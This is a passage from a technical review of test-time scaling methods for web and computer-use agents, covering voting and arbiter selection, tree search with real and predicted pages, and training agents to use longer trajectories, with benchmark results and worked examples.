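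These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because Lee and colleagues chose the best of seven thresholds on the same tasks that they report. Averaged over the thresholds, the WebArena-Lite result is 45.6%, which they count as a gain of 2.4 points over voting. The scores also vary erratically with the threshold. With 20 candidates, the entropy version scored 46.1% at a threshold of 0.4, 40.6% at 0.5 and 47.3% at 0.7. Every score in that sweep corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 165, which suggests single runs with a standard error near 4 points. The evidence that CATTS beats voting is stronger than the evidence for the size of the gain, because CATTS also scored higher on GoBrowse, with 90.4% against 88.0%, and used 23% fewer tokens.

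CATTS still draws every sample on easy steps. In a test with WebArena-Lite, all ten samples agreed on about 40% of steps. *Don't Overthink It* (2026) proposes a controller that draws a small batch first and takes more samples only if those disagree, which would avoid much of the unnecessary sampling.

### Other and stronger models

Lee and colleagues repeated the WebArena-Lite test with two more models from 2026. On Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a single sample and a vote of five both scored 34.5%, so using five times the tokens did not improve the score. One arbiter reached 35.8% and CATTS 40.6%. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the three selectors scored similarly, with 42.2% for voting, 43.2% for the arbiter and 44.0% for CATTS.

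*GTA1* (Savarese, Xiong and Li, 2025) used OpenAI's reasoning model o3 both to propose actions and to judge them. It tested agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in desktop and web applications. Choosing among eight proposals instead of taking the first raised the success rate from 41.3% to 43.4% with a limit of 50 steps, and from 43.4% to 45.2% with a limit of 100. The benefit was larger with a much smaller model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which did better with 32 proposals per step and a limit of 15 steps than with one proposal per step and a limit of 100.

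None of these models is close to the best of late 2026. Evidence suggests that voting helps stronger models less, though it comes mostly from whole runs and single answers. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that require an agent to look up several facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 2.3 distinct action sequences per question on average, and the older Llama 3.1 70B produced 4.2. Voting over three complete runs added 2.0 points for Llama, 0.7 for Claude, 0.5 for GPT-5 and 0.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. About 61% of Claude's errors came on questions where its runs mostly followed the same path to a wrong answer, compared with 25% of Llama's. If the same holds for single steps, CATTS would miss many of a strong model's errors, because it uses the vote whenever the samples agree.

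Reasoning may be part of the cause. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in otherwise identical models and collected 74,944 answers. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on. Weighting votes by the model's confidence did not beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model. On WebArena-Lite, Lee and colleagues' best confidence-weighted version scored 43.8%, compared with 43.2% for plain voting.

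### Why more votes add so little

Samples from one model at one step share its weights, its instructions and the same view of the page. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, expresses the loss as an effective number of votes,

*N*ₑff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two samples. At ρ = 0.3, eight samples are worth 2.6 independent votes, ten are worth 2.7 and twenty are worth 3.0. No number of samples gets beyond 1/ρ, or 3.3. Giving each sample a different strategy in its prompt, the obvious way to reduce ρ, did not help in that study.

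Correlation between samples explains a plateau in performance, but performance declines only if the model prefers a wrong action at some steps. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the chance that a majority vote picks the right one falls to zero as the number of samples increases. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that small models often meet this condition on hard science questions.

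An invented task shows how this can produce a rise followed by a fall. Let the agent choose correctly with probability 0.95 at nineteen steps and 0.4 at one misleading step, where all the wrong samples pick the same action. Even if the samples are independent at each step, the chance of getting through the whole task is:

| Votes per step | Misleading step goes right | Whole task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
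| 1 | 40% | 15% |
| 5 | 32% | 31% |
| 11 | 25% | 25% |
| 21 | 17% | 17% |

Five votes remove nearly all the accidental errors at the easy steps, which outweighs the added errors at the misleading one. Further votes only make the wrong choice at the misleading step more certain. On a task with several misleading steps, voting would hurt performance from the start, as it did for the agent on Online-Mind2Web.

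The million-step Towers of Hanoi run by Meyerson and colleagues avoided most of these problems. Each call received the full position of the disks and a written strategy that determined the next move, so nothing was hidden and the right action was nearly always the most likely one. In two passes over 10,000 sampled steps, GPT-4.1-mini never got the same step wrong both times. Meyerson and colleagues also discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted and sampled again. When they repaired the format instead, the first two votes were both wrong at more steps, because confused reasoning tended to produce both a malformed reply and a bad move.

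A web agent often lacks the information it needs to choose an action, and an arbiter sees the same page that the candidates were generated from. Lee and colleagues had the model merge and rewrite its candidates over several rounds at each step. This used 80 model calls per step and scored 43.6% on WebArena-Lite, while generating ten candidates and using a single arbiter took 11 calls per step and scored 44.0%. They suggest that repeated refinement helps with problems where more thought improves the answer, whereas the right click depends on facts about the site that further reasoning cannot supply.

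## Looking ahead with tree search before acting

An agent that uses tree search tries a candidate action, reads the resulting page, and goes back to try another before committing to one, whereas an arbiter uses only the current page. The hotel agent can open a hotel, find that its rooms are non-refundable, and go back to the results list as though it had never clicked.

The pages the agent can reach form a tree. The current page is the root, each branch is an action, and the node at the end of a branch is the resulting state. Visiting every node is impractical, since five candidate actions per page give 3,125 different sequences of five actions. The program therefore needs a rule for choosing which node to visit next and a value function, which estimates how promising a node is from what the agent has seen on the way to it.

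### Best-first search

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, were the first to show that tree search helps language-model agents on realistic websites. Their program keeps a queue of unvisited nodes, called the frontier, and repeats four steps:

1. Go to the node with the highest priority in the frontier.
2. Score it with the value function, and remember it if it is the best so far.
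3. Stop if the score reaches a threshold θ or the number of visits reaches the budget *c*.
4. Otherwise, unless the node is already *d* actions deep, propose *b* next actions and add the nodes they lead to.

When the search stops, the agent moves to the best node found. If the task is unfinished, a new search starts there.

The value function is a prompt to GPT-4o containing the task and the screenshots so far. Each reply classifies the page as a success (1 point), on track (0.5) or a failure (0), and the score is the average of 20 replies. The model also writes 20 replies to propose actions, and the program keeps the *b* most frequent actions. New nodes take their parent's score as their priority, because scoring each of them immediately would require more backtracking.

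Suppose the hotel agent only has to open a suitable hotel's page. In this invented example, *b* = 2, *d* = 3, *c* = 10 and θ = 0.9, and ties go to the node that joined the frontier first.

| Visit | Page | Priority | Success / on track / failure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Results list | Start | 0 / 16 / 4 | 0.40 |
| 2 | First hotel, non-refundable | 0.40 | 0 / 4 / 16 | 0.10 |
| 3 | List filtered for free cancellation | 0.40 | 0 / 20 / 0 | 0.50 |
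| 4 | Filtered list, sorted by price | 0.50 | 0 / 18 / 2 | 0.45 |
| 5 | Top-rated hotel in the filtered list | 0.50 | 17 / 3 / 0 | 0.925 |

The fifth score passes the threshold, so the agent applies the filter and opens that hotel. The search never visits the pages beyond the non-refundable hotel because their priority is only 0.10. The model has written 100 judgements and 80 proposals to find a two-click path, whereas without search it would have written two replies.

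In the main experiments, with *b* = 5, *d* = 5 and *c* = 20, search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, whose 910 tasks require the agent to understand images on copies of shopping, classified-ad and forum sites. On WebArena's 812 tasks, the rate rose from 15.0% to 19.2%. The weaker Llama-3-70B improved from 7.6% to 16.7% on VisualWebArena, but GPT-4o did the scoring, so part of that gain may come from GPT-4o's judgement.

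Koh and colleagues varied the search settings on 200 VisualWebArena tasks. The agent solved 24.5% of them without search, 32.0% with a budget of five visits and 37.0% with a budget of 20. Looking only one action ahead, with five candidates, also gave 32.0%. The quality of the scores mattered as much as the size of the tree. The full search solved 28.5% of tasks when it used one judgement per page instead of 20. It solved 43.5% when the benchmark's own success checker served as the value function, so more than half the tasks remained unsolved even with perfect recognition of success.

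### Monte Carlo tree search

In best-first search, one unlucky score can send a good page to the bottom of the frontier for good. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, returns to the same branches repeatedly and averages what it finds there. In *EXACT*, Yu and colleagues choose at each node the action with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c*ₚ · *P*(*a*|*s*) · √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

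*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average score so far after taking action *a* in state *s*. *P*(*a*|*s*) is how likely the model is to propose the action, *N*(*s*, *a*) is how many times the program has tried it, and *N*(*s*) is the total number of tries from that state. The second term is large for actions that the model is likely to propose but the program has seldom tried. The constant *c*ₚ, here 1, sets the weight of this term.

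Say the program has tried the first hotel three times, with an average score of 0.2, and the free-cancellation filter once, with a score of 0.5. It has never tried scrolling. If the model proposes the three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their totals are

- first hotel: 0.2 + 0.6 × 2/4 = 0.50
- filter: 0.5 + 0.3 × 2/2 = 0.80
- scrolling: 0 + 0.1 × 2/1 = 0.20

The program follows the filter and explores one node further down that branch. If the new node scores *v*, every action on the path to it gets the update

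*Q* ← *Q* + (*v* − *Q*) / *N*

where *N* includes the new try. A score of 0.7 moves the filter's average from 0.5 to 0.6. When the budget runs out, the agent takes the action with the most tries.

Yu and colleagues made two additions to Monte Carlo tree search and called the result R-MCTS. After each task, the model writes down lessons from its worst mistakes, and the program retrieves them for similar tasks later. In the strongest version, the value function is a debate that calls the model three times: once to argue that the page is promising, once to argue that it is not, and once to decide. All the searches below used GPT-4o on VisualWebArena, with at most five branches per node, a depth of five, and five minutes of search per state.

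| Method | Classifieds | Reddit | Shopping | Tokens relative to no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 28.6% | 13.8% | 23.2% | 1 |
| Best-first search | 33.8% | 21.9% | 30.3% | 4.2 to 5.4 |
| MCTS | 37.6% | 23.8% | 29.4% | 7.2 to 9.5 |
| R-MCTS with debate | 41.0% | 28.7% | 32.3% | 7.4 to 10.1 |

Plain MCTS beat best-first search on two of the three sites and did slightly worse on the third, while using about 1.7 times as many tokens. R-MCTS did better on all three, but some of its advantage comes from using notes on lessons learned in earlier benchmark tasks. On OSWorld's desktop tasks, R-MCTS raised GPT-4o's success rate from 11.2% to 19.4%.

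### Learning the value of a step

Prompting a large model 20 times per page is an expensive way to get a score. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *QLASS*, trained a small model to predict it instead. They let an agent built on Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, explore training tasks and store its attempts as trees. They then worked backwards from the final rewards:

*Q*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = *r*ₜ + γ · max *Q*(*s*ₜ₊₁, *a*)

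Here *r*ₜ is the immediate reward, which is usually zero until the end, and the maximum is taken over the actions tried next. The discount factor γ was 0.9. If the last action of a successful attempt earns a reward of 1, the action before it has a value of 0.9 and the one before that 0.81. A second model learned to predict these values from the history and the proposed action.

The agent looks ahead only during training. At inference, it proposes two actions per step and takes the one with the higher predicted value, without visiting either page first. It never needs to go back, but the quality of its predictions is limited by the quality of its training tasks.

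On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the average reward was 70.3 out of 100, compared with 67.9 for the best of six complete attempts on the same budget. On unfamiliar household tasks in ALFWorld, the averages were 82.8 and 69.4. Both methods pick their final attempt using the environment's own reward. A deployed agent wouldn't have that reward, so the scores show the potential of learned values more than the results to expect in real use.

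### Actions the agent cannot undo

An agent searching the real environment must be able to go back from any page that turns out badly. The browser's back button is unreliable because it can lose the scroll position and any text the agent has typed. Koh and colleagues instead reset the site and replayed the actions that lead to the next node. Reaching a new page four actions deep therefore takes a reset and four actions. In the small tree above, reaching the four pages after the root would take six actions.

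An agent cannot reset a live site, so it cannot undo a purchase or a sent message, and it may not be able to recover a deleted file. Koh and colleagues suggest using a classifier to recognise such actions and keep the search from trying them. This is safer, but many tasks end with such an action. An agent booking a hotel, for example, can look ahead only as far as the "confirm" button and must then decide whether to press it without having seen the outcome.

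Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025), in *WebOperator*, designed a search around this limit. Their program treats scrolling, opening menus and following links as safe, and most button clicks as potentially destructive. It tries safe actions first. After each action it inspects the browser's network traffic, since requests that only fetch data rarely change anything on the server, while requests that submit or delete data usually do. If an action did change the server, the program discards the old tree and makes the current page the new root. This keeps the search from relying on earlier states it may no longer be able to return to, but the traffic check happens too late to prevent an unwanted purchase. The check before the click is cautious, and only about 37% of the actions it flagged turned out to be destructive.

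Going back also takes fewer steps in this system, because the program jumps by web address to the nearest earlier page that survives a refresh and replays only the remaining clicks. It does this in a second browser tab and compares each page with the one it saw before. If they differ, it abandons the attempt and leaves the main tab as it was. Dihan and colleagues note that every such attempt may fail on sites that change constantly, in which case the agent can only move forward.

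They measured the effect of each part with GPT-4o on 155 WebArena tasks. An agent that proposed several actions per step but never went back solved 85 tasks (54.8%). Adding a basic tree search lowered that to 80 (51.6%), and the complete system solved 93 (60.0%). Differences this small could be partly chance. On the full benchmark, the system solved 54.6%, far above the 19.2% that best-first search achieved in 2024 with an earlier version of the same model. Most of that progress came from better agents rather than better search, since the simplest agent in the 155-task test already solved 47.7% without any search.

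Where the environment can be copied, copying it avoids both the replay and the risk. Each branch gets its own copy of a virtual machine or code repository, and the program deletes the copies it doesn't need. This works well for programming because the agent can restore its files at any time. But a copy of the agent's machine doesn't include the hotel's booking server or the recipient's inbox, so copying doesn't make actions that reach beyond the machine any easier to undo.

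### Predicting the next page instead of visiting it

An agent can also predict the outcome of an action before taking it. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces WebDreamer, which uses GPT-4o as a world model, meaning a model that predicts how an environment will change. GPT-4o writes a short description of what would change on the page after each candidate action, and further calls score these descriptions on the same three-level scale of success, on track and failure. The agent carries out the best-scoring action, reads the real page, and starts again.

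The comparison below used 233 VisualWebArena tasks. Steps and times are ranges of the averages for three sites.

| | No lookahead | Real tree search | Predicted pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.6% | 26.2% | 23.6% |
| Steps per task | 3.4 to 5.1 | 9.9 to 13.6 | 4.1 to 5.2 |
| Seconds per task | 68 to 88 | 749 to 972 | 179 to 234 |

Prediction kept about two thirds of the gain from real search in roughly a quarter of the time. It also works on live websites, where resetting is impossible, and raised the success rate on 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks from 26% to 37%. When Gu and colleagues removed the written predictions and scored the candidate actions directly, most of the improvement disappeared.

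These results come from looking one action ahead. When looking two or three actions ahead, WebDreamer still beat the agent without lookahead, but by less. To look further, the model has to propose a next action on a page it has only predicted, and it tended to propose convenient actions that were not available on that page. Every branch then seemed to lead towards success, so the scores no longer separated good actions from bad ones. Errors also accumulate from one predicted page to the next.

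A larger obstacle is that some outcomes depend on information the model cannot have. It can predict that a free-cancellation filter will shorten the list of hotels, because most booking sites work that way, but it cannot predict whether a particular hotel has a room on 14 March. Simulated lookahead is closer to longer thinking than to real search in this respect, because it gets no new information from the site.

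Training helps with the first kind of prediction. Gu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter world model on 3.1 million recorded web interactions, and it came within two points of GPT-4o on all three of their benchmarks. But agents don't necessarily use such a model well. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that agents with access to a simulator hesitated, over-analysed, and misinterpreted its predictions.

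### Search also uses up interactions

Papers on web agents often count only the actions an agent finally commits to. Koh and colleagues limited their searching agent to five actions and found that it beat an agent without search that could take 30, by 26.4% to 19.8%. But each committed action could follow a search of up to 20 nodes, so the searching agent was allowed more observations than the other agent, with as many as 100 page visits, not counting replays.

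Real tree search generates and compares candidate actions, like voting, but it also takes more steps in the environment, like a longer trajectory. This makes it hard to tell which of the two produces the gain. When Dihan and colleagues raised their search budget from 5 steps to 20, success on WebArena rose from 24.4% to 54.6%. Some tasks can't be finished in five steps however well the agent chooses, so the increase reflects the extra steps as well as the benefit of search.

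When best-first search abandons a branch, it drops the pages seen there from the history used to choose later actions, whereas an agent that clicks back during a longer trajectory keeps the visit in its history.

### Search with the models of 2026

An early test suggested that reasoning training does not replace external search, even though it teaches models to consider alternatives and correct themselves before they answer. In a text-only version of the Classifieds tasks, Yu and colleagues found that OpenAI's first small reasoning model, o1-mini, solved 23.9% without search. GPT-4o, which has no such training, solved 22.2% without search and 32.1% with R-MCTS.

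The best recent evidence comes from *Agent Alpha* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2026), which ran MCTS on OSWorld. With GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model, it solved 64.3% of tasks. An existing system, Agent S3, solved 54.3% with the same model by choosing the best of three complete attempts. The search took 1,117 seconds per successful task, about 3.6 times the 313 seconds that the three attempts took. Its prompts also include hints about how the benchmark checks tasks, which may account for part of the ten-point gain.

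Standard MCTS averages the scores along a branch, but Tang and colleagues keep the highest because the agent needs only one route that works. If an action leads to two pages scoring 0.9 and −0.5, the average of 0.2 hides the good page. When the researchers averaged the scores instead, success fell to 45.4%, below the three complete attempts. Success also fell, to 58.0%, when they scored the candidates separately instead of side by side.

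With the stronger GPT-5.2, the search reached 77.3%, compared with about 72% for people. Tang and colleagues give no score for GPT-5.2 in the same system without search, but they report that success rose markedly as the number of branches per node went from one, which makes the tree a single path, to five. The gains levelled off beyond five branches or 20 rounds of search. Some remaining failures occurred because the program could not correctly restore an earlier state of the computer.

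Explicit search therefore still helped reasoning models in early 2026, but it added considerable time. None of these experiments includes GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and search has less to correct when a model makes fewer mistakes.

Search can also produce training data. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes how developers train models on the good trajectories a search finds, so that they learn to deliberate without an external program. *M²-Miner* (2026), for example, uses MCTS to collect training data for agents that operate phones.

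Yu and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o in 2024. They turned each search tree into a single trajectory, including the wrong turns and the backtracking, and trained the model on 35 of these trajectories. The model then explored and backtracked by itself. It solved 27.8% of the Classifieds tasks with little more than a third of the tokens that R-MCTS used. But 28 of the 65 tasks it solved were among the 35 it had trained on, and its success rate on the rest was 18.6%.

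## Letting one agent take more steps in the environment

After Yu and colleagues trained GPT-4o on its own search trees, the model explored and backtracked within a single trajectory. Any agent can do this if it is allowed enough steps.

### Raising the limit and using it

If an agent isn't told its step limit and stops when it considers the task finished, raising the limit can increase the success rate by at most the share of attempts that the old limit cut off.

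In 2025, Liu and colleagues ran a standard search agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers take persistent browsing to find. Raising the limit from 30 uses of each tool to 100 increased the average number of searches from 13.8 to 14.2, and only 0.8% of the questions needed a budget above 50. The agent usually stopped before its context window was full, because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck.

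A low step limit matters more on longer tasks. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh et al., 2026) contains 200 long web tasks modelled on real browsing, such as planning a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums. Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 44.5% of them and took 81 steps on average. A limit of 30 steps, which is generous on WebArena, would therefore have cut off many of its attempts.

### Asking the agent to check again

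To catch an agent that stops too soon, the program running it can prompt it to check whether it has finished. Shen and colleagues tried this with Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, on 62 WebArena tasks. Whenever the agent issued its stop action, the program prompted it to think again, and the agent could then confirm its answer or carry on. After one such check, it changed its action about a quarter of the time. In one task it had stopped at an address book that showed the right address, and after the check it recognized that the task was to change the address.

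The success rate rose from about 23% to at least 28%. That is a difference of three tasks out of 62, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Results improved on most websites but worsened on the map site, perhaps because repeated checks sometimes led the agent to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Too many checks also lowered the overall success rate.

A short calculation shows how the same prompt can help or harm. Say a check turns a wrong result into a right one with probability *r*, and a right result into a wrong one with probability *f*. An agent that succeeded with probability *p* before the check now succeeds with probability

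*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*r*

If a check has a 0.1 probability of repairing a wrong result (*r*) and a 0.1 probability of spoiling a right one (*f*), it raises a 24% success rate to 29% but lowers an 80% success rate to 74%, because the stronger agent has more correct answers to lose. Further checks move both rates towards *r*/(*r* + *f*), which is 50% here. At 80%, a check helps only if *r* is more than four times *f*.

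Liu and colleagues used a more specific prompt, which told the agent that it still had tool budget and should look at other sources. They repeated the prompt until the agent had responded five times in a row without using a tool. Accuracy on BrowseComp rose at first and then stopped improving.

### Telling the agent what budget remains

Liu and colleagues attribute early stopping partly to the fact that a standard agent isn't told how many tool calls it has left. Their Budget Tracker, which requires no extra training, adds a few lines after each tool result with the number of searches and page visits used and remaining. The first message also includes advice on how to behave at different levels of remaining budget.

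The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp.

| Agent | Limit per tool | Accuracy | Searches | Page visits | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents |
| Standard | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 cents |
| Standard | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents |
| With Budget Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 cents |

With a limit of 10, the agent with the tracker was as accurate as the standard agent with a limit of 100, and it cost 31% less. When both agents had a limit of 10, the one with the tracker visited almost twice as many pages, so it relied less on the short extracts in search results.

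The researchers also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, and used two more sets of search questions. At a limit of 100, the tracker raised accuracy in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. Several of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs, but gains in all nine are unlikely to be due to chance. As the limit grew, accuracy with the tracker kept rising after the standard agent's had levelled off.

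A fuller system from the same group, BATS, scored 24.6% on BrowseComp with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a budget of 100 uses of each tool. It keeps a checklist of what it has tried. When the agent proposes an answer, another model call checks it against every clue in the question, then accepts it, continues the same line of enquiry, or switches to another. If the work continues, a short summary replaces the raw history. BATS scored 18.7% when it stopped at the first accepted answer, and 15.4% when the verification step was also removed. The gain of about six points from 18.7% to 24.6% therefore came from using the leftover budget for new attempts and having a model choose among the accepted answers, which is closer to running several attempts than to extending one.

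### Training on gradually longer trajectories

Prompting the agent when it tries to stop cannot teach it when to explore in the middle of a task, so Shen and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B with a simple form of reinforcement learning. The model attempts many training tasks, then learns to imitate the actions from only its successful trajectories.

When training limited the agent to 5 steps, it learned quickly but soon overfitted, and it often stopped early in tests that allowed many more steps. With a limit of 20, it learned slowly. This training rewards every move in a successful trajectory equally, including the useless moves in long ones, so the agent at first associated success with going back and clicking random links.

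Their method, Test-Time Interaction or TTI, starts with a low limit and raises it. They compared two schedules for the limit *h*ᵢ in training round *i*:

- additive: *h*ᵢ = min(*h*ₘᵢₙ + *i*, *h*ₘₐₓ)
- multiplicative: *h*ᵢ = min(*h*ₘᵢₙ × *i*, *h*ₘₐₓ)

With a minimum of 10 steps and a maximum of 30, the additive schedule reaches only 20 steps by the tenth round, while the multiplicative one reaches 30 in the third. After ten rounds, the agent scored 29.5% on the WebArena test tasks with the additive schedule and 32.3% with the multiplicative one. The gap is less than two tasks out of 62, so it is weak evidence for the multiplicative schedule, which Shen and colleagues used in their main experiments.

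The practice set had 128,000 generated tasks on real websites and 11,000 on WebArena's copies of websites. A larger Gemma model judged which attempts had succeeded, and on WebArena it agreed with the benchmark's checker 88.9% of the time. WebVoyager, the other test, has 427 tasks on 13 live sites.

| Training of Gemma 3 12B | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Fixed limit of 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
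| Fixed limit of 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| TTI, from 10 to 30 steps | 64.8% | 26.1% |

Starting training at 30 steps clearly hurt performance on WebVoyager, where the agent drifted into aimless exploration and ended up worse than with no training. The advantage of TTI over a fixed limit of 10 steps is less certain, at 5.7 points on WebVoyager (standard error roughly 3) and 2.3 points on WebArena (standard error roughly 2).

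The trained agent's behaviour changed as intended. Its trajectories shortened at first and then lengthened as the limit rose. It went back and started new searches more often, but wrote less reasoning before each action. In one task, it was asked for the baking temperature of a well-reviewed apple pie. The first recipe had a pop-up it couldn't close and the second gave no temperature, so it returned to the list and chose a third that met all the conditions. Earlier in training, it had kept retrying the first recipe it found.

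Exploration helped most on sites with a lot of information to read. Success rose from 25.7% to 57.1% on the recipe site Allrecipes, but fell from 54.8% to 45.2% on the code-hosting site GitHub, because the agent sometimes left for a web search when the site's own filters would have worked better. The agent could also submit an answer it had already identified as wrong, as when it gave a repository that it had noted was from 2021 for a task that required 2022. Check-again prompts still added a little on top of TTI, though less as training went on.

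In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea, ScalingInter-RL, in five kinds of environment. It raises the maximum number of turns by a fixed amount at regular intervals during training. Their training algorithm compares several attempts at the same task and favours the actions from the better ones, so the agent also learns from failed attempts. On search questions, training with a ten-turn limit from the start did better early but then collapsed, while training with a five-turn limit was stable but reached a lower peak performance.

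The scores below are for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

| Environment | Untrained | Ordinary training | Growing limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 9.8% | 22.0% | 26.0% |
| Search questions | 18.8% | 34.0% | 38.3% |
| TextCraft, a crafting game | 42.0% | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| BabyAI, moving through a grid world | 66.7% | 92.2% | 96.7% |
| SciWorld, simulated experiments | 1.5% | 50.5% | 57.0% |

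Training of any kind produces most of the improvement, and the growing limit adds another 2 to 6.5 points. The WebArena test appears to have only about 50 tasks, so the difference there is two tasks, but the growing limit helped in all five environments. When Xi and colleagues raised the number of turns at test time, both trained and untrained models improved. The trained agent still tended to interact too much. On some web tasks it reached the right page and then clicked, hovered and scrolled without extracting the information it needed.

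### When the agent works past the finish

An agent that keeps acting after it has succeeded can undo its own work. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) reports signs of this in PC Agent-E, a version of the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B that the researchers trained to operate Windows. They tested it on 141 tasks under three different step limits.

| Step limit | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, before training | PC Agent-E |
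|---|---|---|
| 15 | 11.3% | 26.9% |
| 30 | 14.9% | 36.0% |
| 50 | 11.9% | 31.4% |

The extra 20 steps could turn a success into a failure only if the agent kept acting after it had finished. He and colleagues think the score fell mainly because the agent didn't recognise that the task was complete, and its further actions disrupted the correct result. They attribute this to the training data, in which over 90% of the human demonstrations were shorter than about 15 steps. PC Agent-E's score fell by six or seven tasks, which could be chance in a test of this size. The untrained model's score also fell, which gives their explanation some support but doesn't settle it.

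### A statistical definition of the plateau

Li and colleagues tested five models from 2025 on search, coding, reasoning and tool use to find when a longer trajectory stops helping. For each budget of context tokens, the agent restarted the task and had to continue until it had used the whole budget. Most agents improved at first and then levelled off or declined, and some fluctuated or declined from the beginning.

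Small ups and downs make it hard to see where a curve flattens, so Li and colleagues defined the plateau with a statistical test. They compared each budget with the next on the same *n* tasks, drawn from a benchmark of *N*. For each pair they computed

*C*ₖ = *d̄*ₖ − *z* · *σ*ₖ · √((*N* − *n*) / (*N* − 1))

Here *d̄*ₖ is the average change in success from budget *k* to budget *k* + 1. Its standard error, *σ*ₖ, comes from redrawing the tasks at random 10,000 times. The constant *z* is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and the square root corrects for drawing the sample from a finite benchmark. A positive *C*ₖ certifies that accuracy rose. The plateau is the budget reached by the last certified rise,

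*k*⋆ = max{*k* : *C*ₖ > 0} + 1

or the first budget if no rise passes the test.

The search experiment with Qwen3-235B covered 189 tasks at budgets of 64,000, 80,000, 96,000, 112,000 and 128,000 tokens. The first three increases passed the test by shrinking margins. The fourth, to 128,000 tokens, failed with a *C* of −0.045, so the plateau is at 112,000 tokens.

Accuracy did not necessarily fall beyond 112,000 tokens. The test checks whether a rise is certain, and with 189 tasks a modest rise can go undetected. If a fifth of the tasks changed outcome between two budgets, accuracy would have to rise by more than about 5 points to pass, and a *C* of −0.045 would correspond to almost no change. With a larger sample, the plateau might have appeared at a higher budget. The descriptions of the agent's tools also took up nearly 64,000 tokens, because Li and colleagues gave it the tools for every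 domain at once. If the budget includes those descriptions, less than half of the 112,000 tokens were left for work on the task.

Li and colleagues next checked whether a better way of continuing would remove the plateau, using Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash on coding and tool-use tasks. The agent either summarised its progress before each new turn or revised its work after a review by GPT-5, a stronger model. GPT-5's feedback raised the scores, most of all in coding, but all the curves still levelled off or fell. They conclude that the limit is inherent in longer trajectories and doesn't depend on the prompt.

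### Why longer trajectories stop helping

One cause is the growing history, in which old pages, failed attempts and outdated plans compete with the task for the model's attention. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the common term, context rot, and describes it as a sharp fall in performance as the context gets longer, with stale or mistaken text still influencing what the model writes.

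Another cause is that the agent loses correct answers. Li and colleagues followed individual tasks across budgets and found some that the agent solved at a short budget but failed at a longer one. They attribute part of this to interference from the accumulated history. The rest is chance, because each budget was a new run and the agent doesn't act the same way every time. As with retries, more checking helps only if the agent is more likely to catch an error than to discard correct work.

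The agents also did not reliably stop at the right time. The search agent that Liu and colleagues tested stopped with most of its budget unused, while PC Agent-E seemed to continue after finishing its task. A rule that forces every agent to use its whole budget prevents early stopping but makes agents continue after they have finished. Li and colleagues imposed such a rule, so part of the decline they measured may not occur in an agent that can stop when it judges its work complete.

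### Long tasks with the models of 2026

Newer models can benefit from much longer trajectories, though the gains still run out on many tasks. *RoadmapBench* (2026) tests whether agents can do the development work needed to take software from one version to another. Most models gained little after the first 200 steps. Claude Opus 4.7 and the open model GLM-5.1 averaged a similar number of steps (140 and 163), but their success rates differed by more than 20 points, so the quality of the steps mattered more than their number.

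*SWE-Marathon* (2026) contains even longer software projects. The median attempt used 7.6 million tokens and the largest used 877 million, mostly to reread the history. To allow for differences between tasks, the researchers ranked the attempts at each task by token use. The fifth that used the fewest tokens succeeded 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most succeeded 8.3%. A long run is therefore no sign of progress, but these figures do not show that a larger budget does harm, because struggling agents work for longer.

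Results in robot control are similar. In *OpenRUA* (2026), coding agents operate robots by writing and running programs, and success rose with the number of turns allowed. But failed attempts were longer than successful ones, with a median of 131 turns versus 97 for Claude Opus 5 and 84 versus 72 for Claude Fable 5.1. Sonnet 5 needed far more turns than either, and although its price per token was the lowest, each success cost $93.30, five to eight times as much as with the other two models. The success curves count an attempt as successful from the first moment it meets the goal, so they can never fall and would not show if an agent later undid its success, as PC Agent-E did.

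On long office-style tasks, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) found that each further point of success took more tokens than the last. Claude Opus 4.8 scored about two points higher than Opus 4.7 but wrote about 225,000 tokens per task, compared with about 150,000. This compares two models rather than two budgets for the same model, but it suggests that small gains near the top require many more tokens. Taking more turns did not by itself complete more tasks. The agents that did best for a given number of turns took several actions in each turn.

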